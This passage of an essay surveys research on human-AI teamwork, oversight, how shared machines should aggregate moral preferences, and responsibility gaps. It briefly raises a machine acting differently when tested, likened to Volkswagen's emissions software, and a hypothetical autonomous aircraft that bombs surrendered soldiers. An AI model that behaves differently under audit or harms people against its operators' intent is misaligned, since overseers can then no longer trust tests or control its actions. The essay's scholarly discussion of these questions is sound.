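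Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a general version for yes-or-no questions in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Any fixed rule that turns the two parties' probabilities into an answer will, in some situations, do worse than the *less* accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. Such a rule can safely depart from that party's answer only when the other party is completely sure the answer is wrong. Combining their judgments more freely requires independent errors, or data on how the two parties' errors coincide. The office in the example could divide its cases well because it knew both parties' record on each kind of case.

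In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested sorting by confidence with more than 420 lay participants and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The questions ranged from general knowledge to spotting deception. The model alone scored 68.9 per cent, a majority vote of the participants 49.9 per cent, and the best combination 69.3 per cent. The study was far too small to show that the 0.4-point gain over the model alone is real.

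Neither requirement was well met. The model was wrong and the majority of people right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even assigning each question perfectly to the people or the model would have given only about 78 per cent accuracy. The model's confidence did little to identify those questions, and in the deception tasks it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Yet the differences between people's mistakes and the model's were most useful in the deception tasks. In one set of tasks, people detected attempts at social manipulation while the model detected technical threats. Experts might have done better than the lay participants, but a stronger model would leave them fewer errors to find.

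### A better delegate can be a worse machine

Delegation is harder in one respect, because the person doesn't review the machine's result. She has to decide whether to hand over a case using only what she can see beforehand, and some cases that look identical to her need different actions. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) ask how to build a machine for someone in this position.

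One of their examples is a shopping agent. The user knows how badly she needs an item, the agent has information about the state of the market, and neither can pass all of this to the other. The right action is the highest price worth paying. The numbers in the grid come from another of their examples, and the labels are mine.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
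| Need A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Need B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Need C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Need D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The user sees only the row and the agent only the column. All 16 combinations are equally likely, and the penalty for a wrong price is the square of the error. For need C, the user can pay 40 without knowing the market. In any other row, her best choice alone is to pay the row's average of 12, which is often far off, so she delegates.

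An agent designed to do well alone would pay the average of each column: 14, 12, 40 and 10. Need C raises three of those averages, but the user never delegates it. If the designer leaves that row out, the agent pays about 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0. Tested alone on all 16 combinations, the new agent has a higher average penalty, about 268 instead of 202. But when the user handles need C, the new agent lowers the pair's average penalty from 54.5 to 5.3, so a buyer who ranked the two agents by their solo scores would choose the wrong one.

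The model assumes that the user knows, for every kind of case she can distinguish, whether she or the agent does better. If she sometimes delegates need C by mistake, each mistake does more damage with the specialised agent. That agent remains the better choice until she wrongly delegates about 43 per cent of need C cases, though this figure is specific to the example.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general. A developer can instead watch which cases people hand over, retrain the delegate on those, and repeat. In simulations this often worked well, though it could settle on a design that was not the best.

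### Why overseers miss errors

Governments often count on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made by machines alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies require. An agency can also easily get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official approve whatever the machine recommends.

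Over-reliance, or automation bias, means that people check less once a system has given its answer. They overlook a problem because no alert went off, or follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Automating part of a job can also make the rest harder and erode the skills needed for it. Some overseers have no time to check, like the ambulance nurses who made little use of their software's explanations during the simulated pandemic. Others have no information beyond what the machine had, so they have little basis for disagreeing with it.

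Green also objects that a nominal overseer creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt an algorithm that nobody would trust unsupervised. I think he is right about this, but his claim that people generally override algorithms for the worse is too broad, since the endoscopists and the people who classified birds improved on their machines' decisions. His claim fits best where the overseer is less accurate than the system, which will become more common as systems improve.

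The remedies tested so far have had mixed results. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the machine's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but that comparison is exploratory. Campagner and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation can make people defer more to the machine, and suggest using explanations to show how much to trust it in each case.

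To help people catch a model's errors, Xu and colleagues showed them its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7. Participants tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was correct, so the method mostly helped them copy the model's right answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which was not statistically significant.

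Researchers also tried breaking each question into smaller ones and giving people the parts the model was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by nearly 42 on graduate-level science questions. Accuracy at detecting deception did not change. The model had split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, none of which covered whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

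Dividing the work beforehand looks more promising. *AutoAnalysis* links it to better results, whether the comparison is with people alone or with whichever of the person or machine does better alone. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, so this link justifies running trials but is not firm enough to build on. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) lists related techniques, including programs that learn when to defer to a person and programs that narrow a person's options.

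### Accuracy without an answer key

All these scores weight errors equally. Suppose that in the office example an error in an unusual case does five times as much harm as one in a routine case. The machine makes four errors in routine cases and eight in unusual ones, for a total harm of 44. The person makes 16 in routine cases and two in unusual ones, for a total of 26. The machine is still more accurate, but the person is now the better choice if only one of them decides. If the machine takes the routine cases and the person takes the unusual ones, they make four and two errors respectively, for a total harm of 14. People who agree on every right answer may still disagree about how much more harm an error in an unusual case does, and so about who should decide.

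The scores also require a known right answer. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity by the errors that the person, the machine and the team each make in approximating a "ground truth". For a medical image, the ground truth may be a later test result or a consensus of experts, but nobody can supply one for whether a drone should profile a man who keeps passing the same doorway.

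If the majority view substitutes for a correct answer, every dissent counts as an error. Suppose 60 per cent of people would profile the man and 40 per cent would not, and opinion splits 60 to 40 on every other case as well. A machine that always gives the majority's answer then scores 100 per cent, so no team could beat it. People score 60 per cent on average, though none of them has made a factual mistake.

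It seems better to separate the parts of a decision that have a single right answer from those that don't. One can check a prediction about whether a patient will survive without intensive care against what happens, so the figures in this section apply to it. They don't apply to how much weight to give a patient's age, because one can't check that against an outcome. For that part, one could ask whether a nurse would still stand by her decision after time to reflect, and whether the software made that more likely. By that standard, two nurses could decide differently and both be right.

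## Whose moral rules should a shared machine follow?

Two nurses can weigh a patient's age differently and both be right, but software that allocates beds for both of them has to use a single weight. The same problem arises with any machine that serves many people. A robotaxi operator, for example, sets one rule for how every car in its fleet behaves at a junction, replacing the separate choices that thousands of human drivers would make based on their own ideas of courtesy.

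One option is to let each user set the rule. This works when the consequences fall on the user, as with an agent that sorts her mail. It works badly for a self-driving car, because the people it might hit have no say in its settings and buyers tend to want a car that protects whoever is inside. When a machine affects people who disagree, someone has to choose one rule, and those who preferred another need a reason to accept it.

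### Society in the loop

A person who supervises a machine can catch its mistakes and answer for them, but this assumes that everyone already agrees on what the machine should do. A pilot watching an autopilot is in that position, since everyone on board wants the plane to land safely. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) argues that such supervision is not enough for a system that affects many people with competing interests, such as software that controls millions of cars or filters the news for millions of voters. He condenses his proposal into one line:

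society in the loop = human in the loop + social contract

In social contract theory, a government is legitimate because the people it governs consent to it, and they have reason to consent because it lets strangers cooperate. Rahwan wants the people affected by an algorithm to reach a similar agreement. They would have to settle trade-offs between values, such as privacy and security, and decide who benefits and who loses out. For example, driverless cars could make roads safer mainly for passengers or mainly for pedestrians. Somebody would then have to check that the machine follows the agreement.

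This loop is much slower than an operator's, so it could set the rule for when drones profile people, but not decide whether a drone should profile a particular man who keeps passing the same doorway.

Societies already make bargains like this. A speed limit of zero would end road deaths, but nobody wants one, so regulators look for a limit the public will tolerate. The equivalent bargain is harder to see in an algorithm than on a speed limit sign, because a car's balance between passengers and pedestrians may result from many small design choices and change as the car's software learns.

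Rahwan takes seriously the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that ordinary people cannot know enough to judge every question of policy. Rahwan replies that experts can supply facts but cannot dictate values. An engineer can estimate how many pedestrians a setting will injure, but she cannot work out from her training how many minutes of commuting are worth one injury. That is a good reason to ask the public, though it leaves open how to combine their many answers into one rule.

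### Three groups and one fleet

Suppose a town has to give its self-driving taxis one rule for crowded streets. Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers are three groups of equal size. The table shows how many minutes each person would save per week, compared with having no common rule. (The numbers are invented.)

| Rule | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Passengers | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
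| Assertive | 2 | 2 | 40 | 44 | 160 |
| Yielding | 12 | 12 | 1 | 25 | 144 |
| Mixed | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 729 |

Adding up the benefits selects the assertive rule. A majority vote selects the yielding rule, because pedestrians and cyclists prefer it to both alternatives and outvote the passengers. Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects the mixed rule because it has the highest *product* of benefits. The product falls sharply when any group gets almost nothing. Raising one group's benefit from 1 minute to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 40 to 41 adds only 2.5 per cent.

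Everyone in this town has reported their interests honestly, and nobody disputes the numbers. The outcome still depends entirely on the method, so choosing the method is a moral decision.

### Putting crashes to a vote

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Its website showed a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked visitors which of two groups it should spare. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied the species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status of the characters, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

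The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In dilemmas about age, respondents spared the young about three times in four, 49 percentage points more often than the old. Respondents also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

Awad and colleagues found three clusters among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. If a carmaker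 used the worldwide average everywhere, its rule would therefore fit some regions poorly.

Public preferences can also conflict with a country's considered rules. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that cars in such dilemmas must not distinguish between people by age or other personal features. Awad and colleagues warn that policymakers who refuse to favour children should be ready to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child to spare an adult. They do not claim that Germany should follow the survey.

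Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned answers from the same website into a working decision procedure. They start with 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people, whom they treat as voters. From each voter's choices they estimate a list of weights, one for each of 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of children or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The model of a voter is

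probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* = Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*))

Here *x* and *z* list the features of the two outcomes, and *β* lists the voter's weights. Multiplying each difference in features by its weight and adding the results gives the difference in score. Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns that difference into a probability, so a difference of zero means the voter is equally likely to choose either outcome.

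The next step is to average all the voters' weights into a single list, because a car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models. When a new dilemma arises, the car scores each available outcome with the averaged weights and takes the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only as a last resort, when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

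In tests on 3,000 dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two outcomes to choose from, and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but these figures do not measure whether the individual models match the voters or whether the decisions are right. Each voter answered only about 14 questions. In simulations with 20 invented voters who answered 30 questions each, the estimated models picked the same winner as the true ones 84 per cent of the time. This rose to 89 per cent with 40 voters, so a larger electorate makes up for some of the imprecision in the estimates.

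### Objections to voting

The Moral Machine recorded clicks on a website rather than considered judgments. Visitors chose to take part, may have thought for only a few seconds, and saw scenarios in which the car knew for certain who would die. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that combining many voters' answers cancels out much of the resulting noise, but this works for random mistakes and not for shared prejudices. If most people slightly favour executives over homeless people, a larger sample only measures that bias more precisely. Awad and colleagues found that people in more unequal countries more strongly preferred to save high-status characters, which suggests that the survey partly records the injustices people are used to.

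A better reply is to choose the voters more carefully. Some of the same researchers applied the method with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches donated food with organisations such as food pantries. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom compared up to 100 pairs of options. The resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. These voters knew the work and were affected by the results, but consulting a few dozen people is much easier than consulting everyone who uses a road.

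Arrow's theorem and cyclic majorities, where most voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, raise a different difficulty. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters within their model. Plurality (most first places), the Borda count (points by rank) and other common rules all accept the outcome with the highest average score as a winner. This is because the averaged model places all outcomes on one scale and treats disagreement as random variation around it, so its majorities cannot form a cycle. Majorities of actual voters still can, but the averaging hides these cycles. The high rate of agreement in the tests suggests that this rarely matters for car crashes, though it could matter more in a society split into firmly opposed groups.

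Majorities can also wrong minorities. Suppose 80 per cent of voters want the car to favour the young and 20 per cent want the opposite just as strongly. If their weights on youth are +1 and −1, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the minority loses every case decided by age. But a minority with stronger preferences can win. If 60 per cent have a weight of +1 and 40 per cent a weight of −2, the average is −0.2. This can happen because the voting system averages the strength of people's preferences rather than counting votes, and it infers that strength partly from how consistently each person answers.

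Legal rights offer one protection. If the law forbids distinctions by age, as the German commission recommended, designers can remove age from the features, and the majority's view of it no longer counts. Sharing out decisions over time is another protection. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules for a series of decisions, using a separate model of Moral Machine respondents for each country. Under proportional rules, a group with a fifth of the votes should get its way about a fifth of the time. This seems fair for food deliveries, where a pantry that misses out today can come first tomorrow. It is much less attractive for crashes, because whether a pedestrian lived would depend on which group's turn it was to decide.

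### Adding up benefits or reaching agreement

The sum in the taxi example gives a passenger's minute the same weight as a pedestrian's. But passengers can read or sleep while they wait, so suppose their minutes count only a quarter as much. The assertive rule then scores 2 + 2 + 10 = 14, the mixed rule 20.25 and the yielding rule 24.25, so the yielding rule now comes first. A sum is only as reliable as the weights given to each group's benefits, and people who disagree about values often disagree about these weights too. The usual defence of summing is that any policy that helps some people and harms others has to compare the effects somehow, and that people can at least criticise a weight that is stated.

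The product needs no exchange rate. Dividing every passenger benefit by four divides all three products by four, and the mixed rule still wins. This is one attraction of contractualism, the family of moral theories in which a rule is right if the people it affects could agree to it. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compare the Nash product with the utilitarian sum:

- utilitarian sum: choose the option with the highest total of *b* × *u* over all groups
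- Nash product: choose the option for which multiplying *u* to the power *b* across all groups gives the highest result

In both, *u* is the benefit to a group and *b* is its share of the population. Both belong to one family of rules that differ in how heavily they penalize inequality. With no penalty, the rule is the sum. With a moderate penalty, it is the Nash product, and with an unlimited penalty, it is the Rawlsian rule, which depends only on the benefit to the worst-off group.

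Moore and colleagues asked adults in the United States to advise an imaginary health department. In each scenario, three proposals would help three groups by different amounts, and participants chose the "best compromise". For example, one proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal scores higher if the three savings are added (203 to 153), but the equal one scores higher if they are multiplied (132,651 to 10,201).

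In the main set of scenarios where the two methods disagreed, participants chose the Nash option in 68 per cent of their answers and the utilitarian option in 14 per cent. In the rest, they chose a proposal that neither method recommended. The Nash option's share was higher, at 76 per cent, when participants saw a chart in which the proposal with the highest *sum* covered the largest area. The Nash option also did better than the Rawlsian rule and a version of the sum that penalised inequality.

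The result is weaker among participants who saw only numbers. They chose the Nash option 54 per cent of the time, but when both methods favoured the same proposal, they picked it in only 42 per cent of answers, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Many had probably not worked out what the proposals did. The word "compromise" in the question may also have influenced the answers, since it suggests giving everyone something. People asked which proposal did the most good might have chosen differently.

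How often the methods disagree depends on the problem. Moore and colleagues roughly estimate that they disagree in 0.7 per cent of cases drawn from the Moral Machine data, but in 15 per cent of cases from a collection of everyday dilemmas and the values relevant to them. A designer could therefore ignore the difference in some applications but not in others.

Bargaining is also flawed, because it rewards people who can do without an agreement. In the taxi example, everyone's fallback was zero. Suppose instead that passengers would save 8 minutes a week even with no common rule, because the taxi company would then drive as it pleased. They would reject the yielding rule, which would leave them worse off than no agreement. Their gain from an agreement would be 32 minutes under the assertive rule and 1 under the mixed one, so the products would be 2 × 2 × 32 = 128 and 9 × 9 × 1 = 81. Bargaining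 would now select the assertive rule simply because the passengers have a better fallback.

Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they will occupy. The philosopher Derek Leben, whose proposal Rahwan describes, applies this idea to cars. He argues that people who did not know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians would want the car to make the worst outcome as mild as possible. But the economist John Harsanyi thought that people behind the same veil would choose whatever gave the best result on average, which leads back to judging outcomes by their sum. The veil does not determine how much risk people would accept, although it keeps them from using bargaining power.

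### Changing minds before counting them

Voting and bargaining take people's preferences as they are. Deliberation lets people hear from others and revise their views, which addresses the complaint that survey answers are hasty.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used public input to write principles for a language model. They built on constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written list of principles called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read these principles and argue about them, an advantage over training on ratings by hired workers.

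Huang and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 adults chosen to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements that a model could not be trained to follow, which left 275.

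They then sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement as follows:

score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement scores 0.5 if everyone in one group and half of the other support it, and 0.64 if 80 per cent of each group do. Multiplying the groups' levels of support penalises an option that one side dislikes, as the Nash product does, and counts each group equally whatever its size. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72, the score of a statement with 85 per cent support in each group.

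The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and math tests. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing to answer. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison still shows that a company could use the public's principles without making its model less capable.

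*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". Huang and colleagues chose their scoring method partly to prevent this, but it protects a large opposing camp much better than a small one. If a tenth of each group rejects a statement, the statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and enters the constitution, even if all the objectors belong to the same religious minority. The method protects only groups that the sorting finds, and here it found two.

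### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used a language model as a mediator. They named the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In their experiments, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

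Each participant writes an opinion in private. The system drafts many group statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and runs a simulated election to choose which drafts to show. Participants rank these, then write private criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, which participants also rank. Finally, they choose between the winning original and the winning revision.

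Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators, whom they trained and paid a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. In other tests they chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time, and a further experiment confirmed that the criticisms themselves had improved it. Participants' views also moved closer together after deliberation with the machine, but not when they only read each other's opinions.

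Agreement is not always a good sign, since a minority may just have given in. Support for the majority's position did grow during deliberation, but the machine also worked the minority's criticisms into its revised statements. Outside judges thought its statements captured the majority's view better than the human mediators' did, and saw no significant difference in whether they included the minority's. A group can also endorse a statement because it is vague. Everyone in the town might agree that "taxis should balance speed with safety", but the engineers still wouldn't know which of the three rules to install.

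The main worry about deliberation is that the participants may not represent the people affected. Tessler and colleagues say that users must be representative and willing to take part in good faith. They recruited most of their participants through an online platform, but obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of UK residents. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter produced poor data. But people who have never heard of a chatbot may still have to deal with a company that uses one. Their sample also contained only Americans, while people all over the world use such models. They don't claim that it represents all these users, and argue that organisers should name the public they have in mind so that others can see who is missing. Doing so still doesn't give the people left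 out a vote.

### Checking that the machine keeps the agreement

After people have agreed on a rule, they need to know whether the machine follows it. Rahwan argues that they can't learn much from reading its code, because discrimination and similar faults often arise only when an algorithm runs on real data. He suggests that auditors test the machine's behaviour instead. They could send made-up job applications to a hiring program, or run a car through simulated traffic to see whether it shifts risk from passengers to cyclists.

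A machine may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that kept their emissions at acceptable levels in official tests but not on the road. Rahwan notes that a driverless car could recognise a simulation by its unusual number of moral dilemmas, so auditors would have to keep monitoring the cars in real traffic as well.

Principles written in ordinary language are harder to audit. Huang and colleagues say they have no direct measure of whether a model behaves consistently with its constitution, and rely on indirect evidence such as the bias tests. Auditing would be easier for the town with the taxis. If it adopted the mixed rule and pedestrians saved 3 minutes a week instead of 9, it could take the figures to the company without needing to see the code.

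## Who answers for a shared decision that goes wrong?

If a town's taxis break the agreed rule, the town can complain to the company. It is harder to say who should answer for the death when a taxi kills a cyclist even though the programmers worked carefully, the passenger had no controls, and the software had changed how it drove since the taxi left the factory.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that separates three kinds of responsibility gap after a harm: nobody accounts for it publicly, nobody deserves blame for it, or nobody pays compensation. Two more gaps can exist before any harm occurs, when nobody has a duty to prevent it or nobody is disposed to take responsibility for what the machine does. Closing one gap may leave others open. For example, if an autonomous vehicle kills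 a cyclist, an insurer can compensate the family even if nobody did anything wrong.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
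3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for some of its acts, and nobody else had enough control either.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

When an ordinary object causes harm, people usually blame whoever had control over it. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because he knew how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day makes an executive miss an important meeting by leaving her waiting for half an hour. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable even if the manufacturer did everything right. Human supervision often can't prevent these errors, either because the machine works too fast or because it replaces an absent expert, like a program that diagnoses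 lung cancer where there is no pathologist.

The second step is the weakest. The manufacturer cannot predict that this executive will miss this meeting, but it can estimate how often its lifts will strand somebody. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a particular machine will work. But people often answer for risks they know only as statistics. A drug company that expects its product to harm one patient in 10,000 has to justify selling it and warn the buyers. Matthias himself accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without adequate warnings.

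Harm sometimes happens already without anyone being to blame. Matthias says that if a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Learning machines could make such cases much more common.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues against using autonomous weapons at all, because a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. He imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden, and he rules out each candidate for responsibility. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the risk, or if the aircraft acted on what it had learned since they built it. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as he would when firing artillery, but the more the aircraft chooses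 its own targets, the less fair it is to blame him. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid this problem for a time. Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement eventually, because combat is getting faster and an enemy can jam the communication links.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them. But this comparison also counts against his argument, because most people would severely blame a commander who sends children into battle for giving them those decisions, even though he doesn't control everything they do. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were close enough to artillery for the officer to answer for them, so his argument applies only to machines with considerably more autonomy.

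### Sharing, assigning and tracing responsibility

In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies that armies already distribute responsibility along a chain of command. One person approves a weapon, another sets the rules for using it, and another decides where to send it. Each can answer for their own part of the decision. This works well if one of them was careless. But if all of them acted carefully and the aircraft still bombed the prisoners, spreading responsibility among more people still leaves no one to blame.

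Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person who takes a prestigious office should agree to answer for the machine's acts, even if nothing else connects her to them. Her consent makes it less unfair to hold her responsible, provided she was free to refuse the post. The agreement also ensures that somebody will explain what happened. But it doesn't make her guilty of what the machine did, just as a minister who resigns over an official's crime isn't guilty of that crime.

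A third reply is that whoever deployed the machine is responsible because of decisions they made earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she crashes, but she could have decided not to drink before driving. Similarly, a company may be unable to control its taxi at a junction, but it could decide beforehand whether the taxi was ready for that junction. This reasoning covers most of the harms a company can foresee, including those where it can predict how often they will happen but not when or where.

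These replies leave a much smaller gap, which is harm that careful people could not reasonably have foreseen. According to Danaher, the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that even this is a gap, because if nobody can fittingly be blamed, the demand for a culprit was mistaken. That seems right for the lift, since the executive probably wants only compensation. It is less satisfying for the families of the bombed soldiers, who want to know who decided to kill the soldiers and why.

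### Blaming the nearest person

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that it often falls on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The term compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built and managed it.

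One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure but jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

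The operators made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the clogged equipment and had told workers to test the valves in a way that cut corners. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* still reported that the cause was primarily "human error". A presidential commission found systemic problems but wrote that the accident would have been minor without the human failures.

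Elish chose her cases to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how common it is. She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, though she was writing before it was clear whether the safety driver would face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver is a less sympathetic example than the plant's operators, because federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But the investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation.

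### Meaningful human control

An operator can be at the controls of a machine and still lack the kind of control that would make it fair to blame her. This is the idea behind the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no universally accepted definition.

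The best-known philosophical account comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapt a theory on which a person is responsible for an act if it came from a decision process that responds to reasons and that she has accepted as her own. They set two conditions for machines:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
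- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of it, and its acts can be traced back to her.

A system can produce good results without tracking the right facts. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the pictures of wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that identified soldiers by a similarly irrelevant feature would fail the tracking condition even if it had never hit a civilian.

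Neither condition requires a person to approve every act. The drone that profiles people by rules fixed in advance could be under meaningful control if it responded to the reasons behind those rules and somebody understood how it might fail. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, could shut off pumps but did not know the reactor's state, so their presence alone did not satisfy the tracing condition.

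The account leaves open whose reasons the machine should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a machine can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. The tracing condition is also hard to meet when nobody fully understands a system. In that case, the account gives a reason to redesign the system or not to use it, but doesn't identify anyone to blame once the system has caused harm.

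### When a gap might be welcome

Although most of this debate assumes that responsibility gaps are bad, Danaher argues that people should welcome some of them because machines can relieve people of tragic choices. He calls a choice tragic if moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that she has failed the other. Danaher borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's comparison of moral conflicts to conflicts between desires. Someone who gives up one holiday for another may still want the one she missed, whereas someone who discovers that her wedding was on a Saturday stops believing it was on a Friday.

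People cope with tragic choices by pretending that nothing is lost, which requires self-deception; by taking responsibility, which can bring guilt and unfair blame; or by handing the choice to somebody else, which may only move the distress to that person. For example, social media companies employ content moderators to look at disturbing material so that users don't have to, and the moderators suffer for it. A machine can take over a tragic choice without suffering. But Danaher argues that people gain the full benefit only if they do not then trace the responsibility back to whoever handed the choice over.

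One objection is that a lottery would do as well. If a life raft can hold only two of three sailors, drawing lots is quick, impartial and requires no judgment about whose life is worth more. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes the best method, and adds that machines can help run large ones, but he replies that many tragic choices are less evenly balanced. Drawing lots would be a strange way for a health service to divide money among hospitals, because the service must weigh many considerations and needs a delegate that can do so.

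This reply answers the objection but creates a difficulty for his main argument. A machine that weighs reasons gives some more weight than others, and people can ask who chose those weights, or who accepted a machine whose weights nobody chose. Danaher suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable because it does not make the trade-offs explicit. But he also says that people should delegate a tragic choice only if they are confident that the machine engages with the moral trade-offs, and opacity makes that confidence hard to justify.

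The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for it, so hospital managers who would answer for dividing a budget themselves should also answer for letting a machine divide it. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the resulting choice is tragic, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field. He also thinks the managers would not have deserved blame for an unavoidable tragedy even if they had divided the budget themselves.

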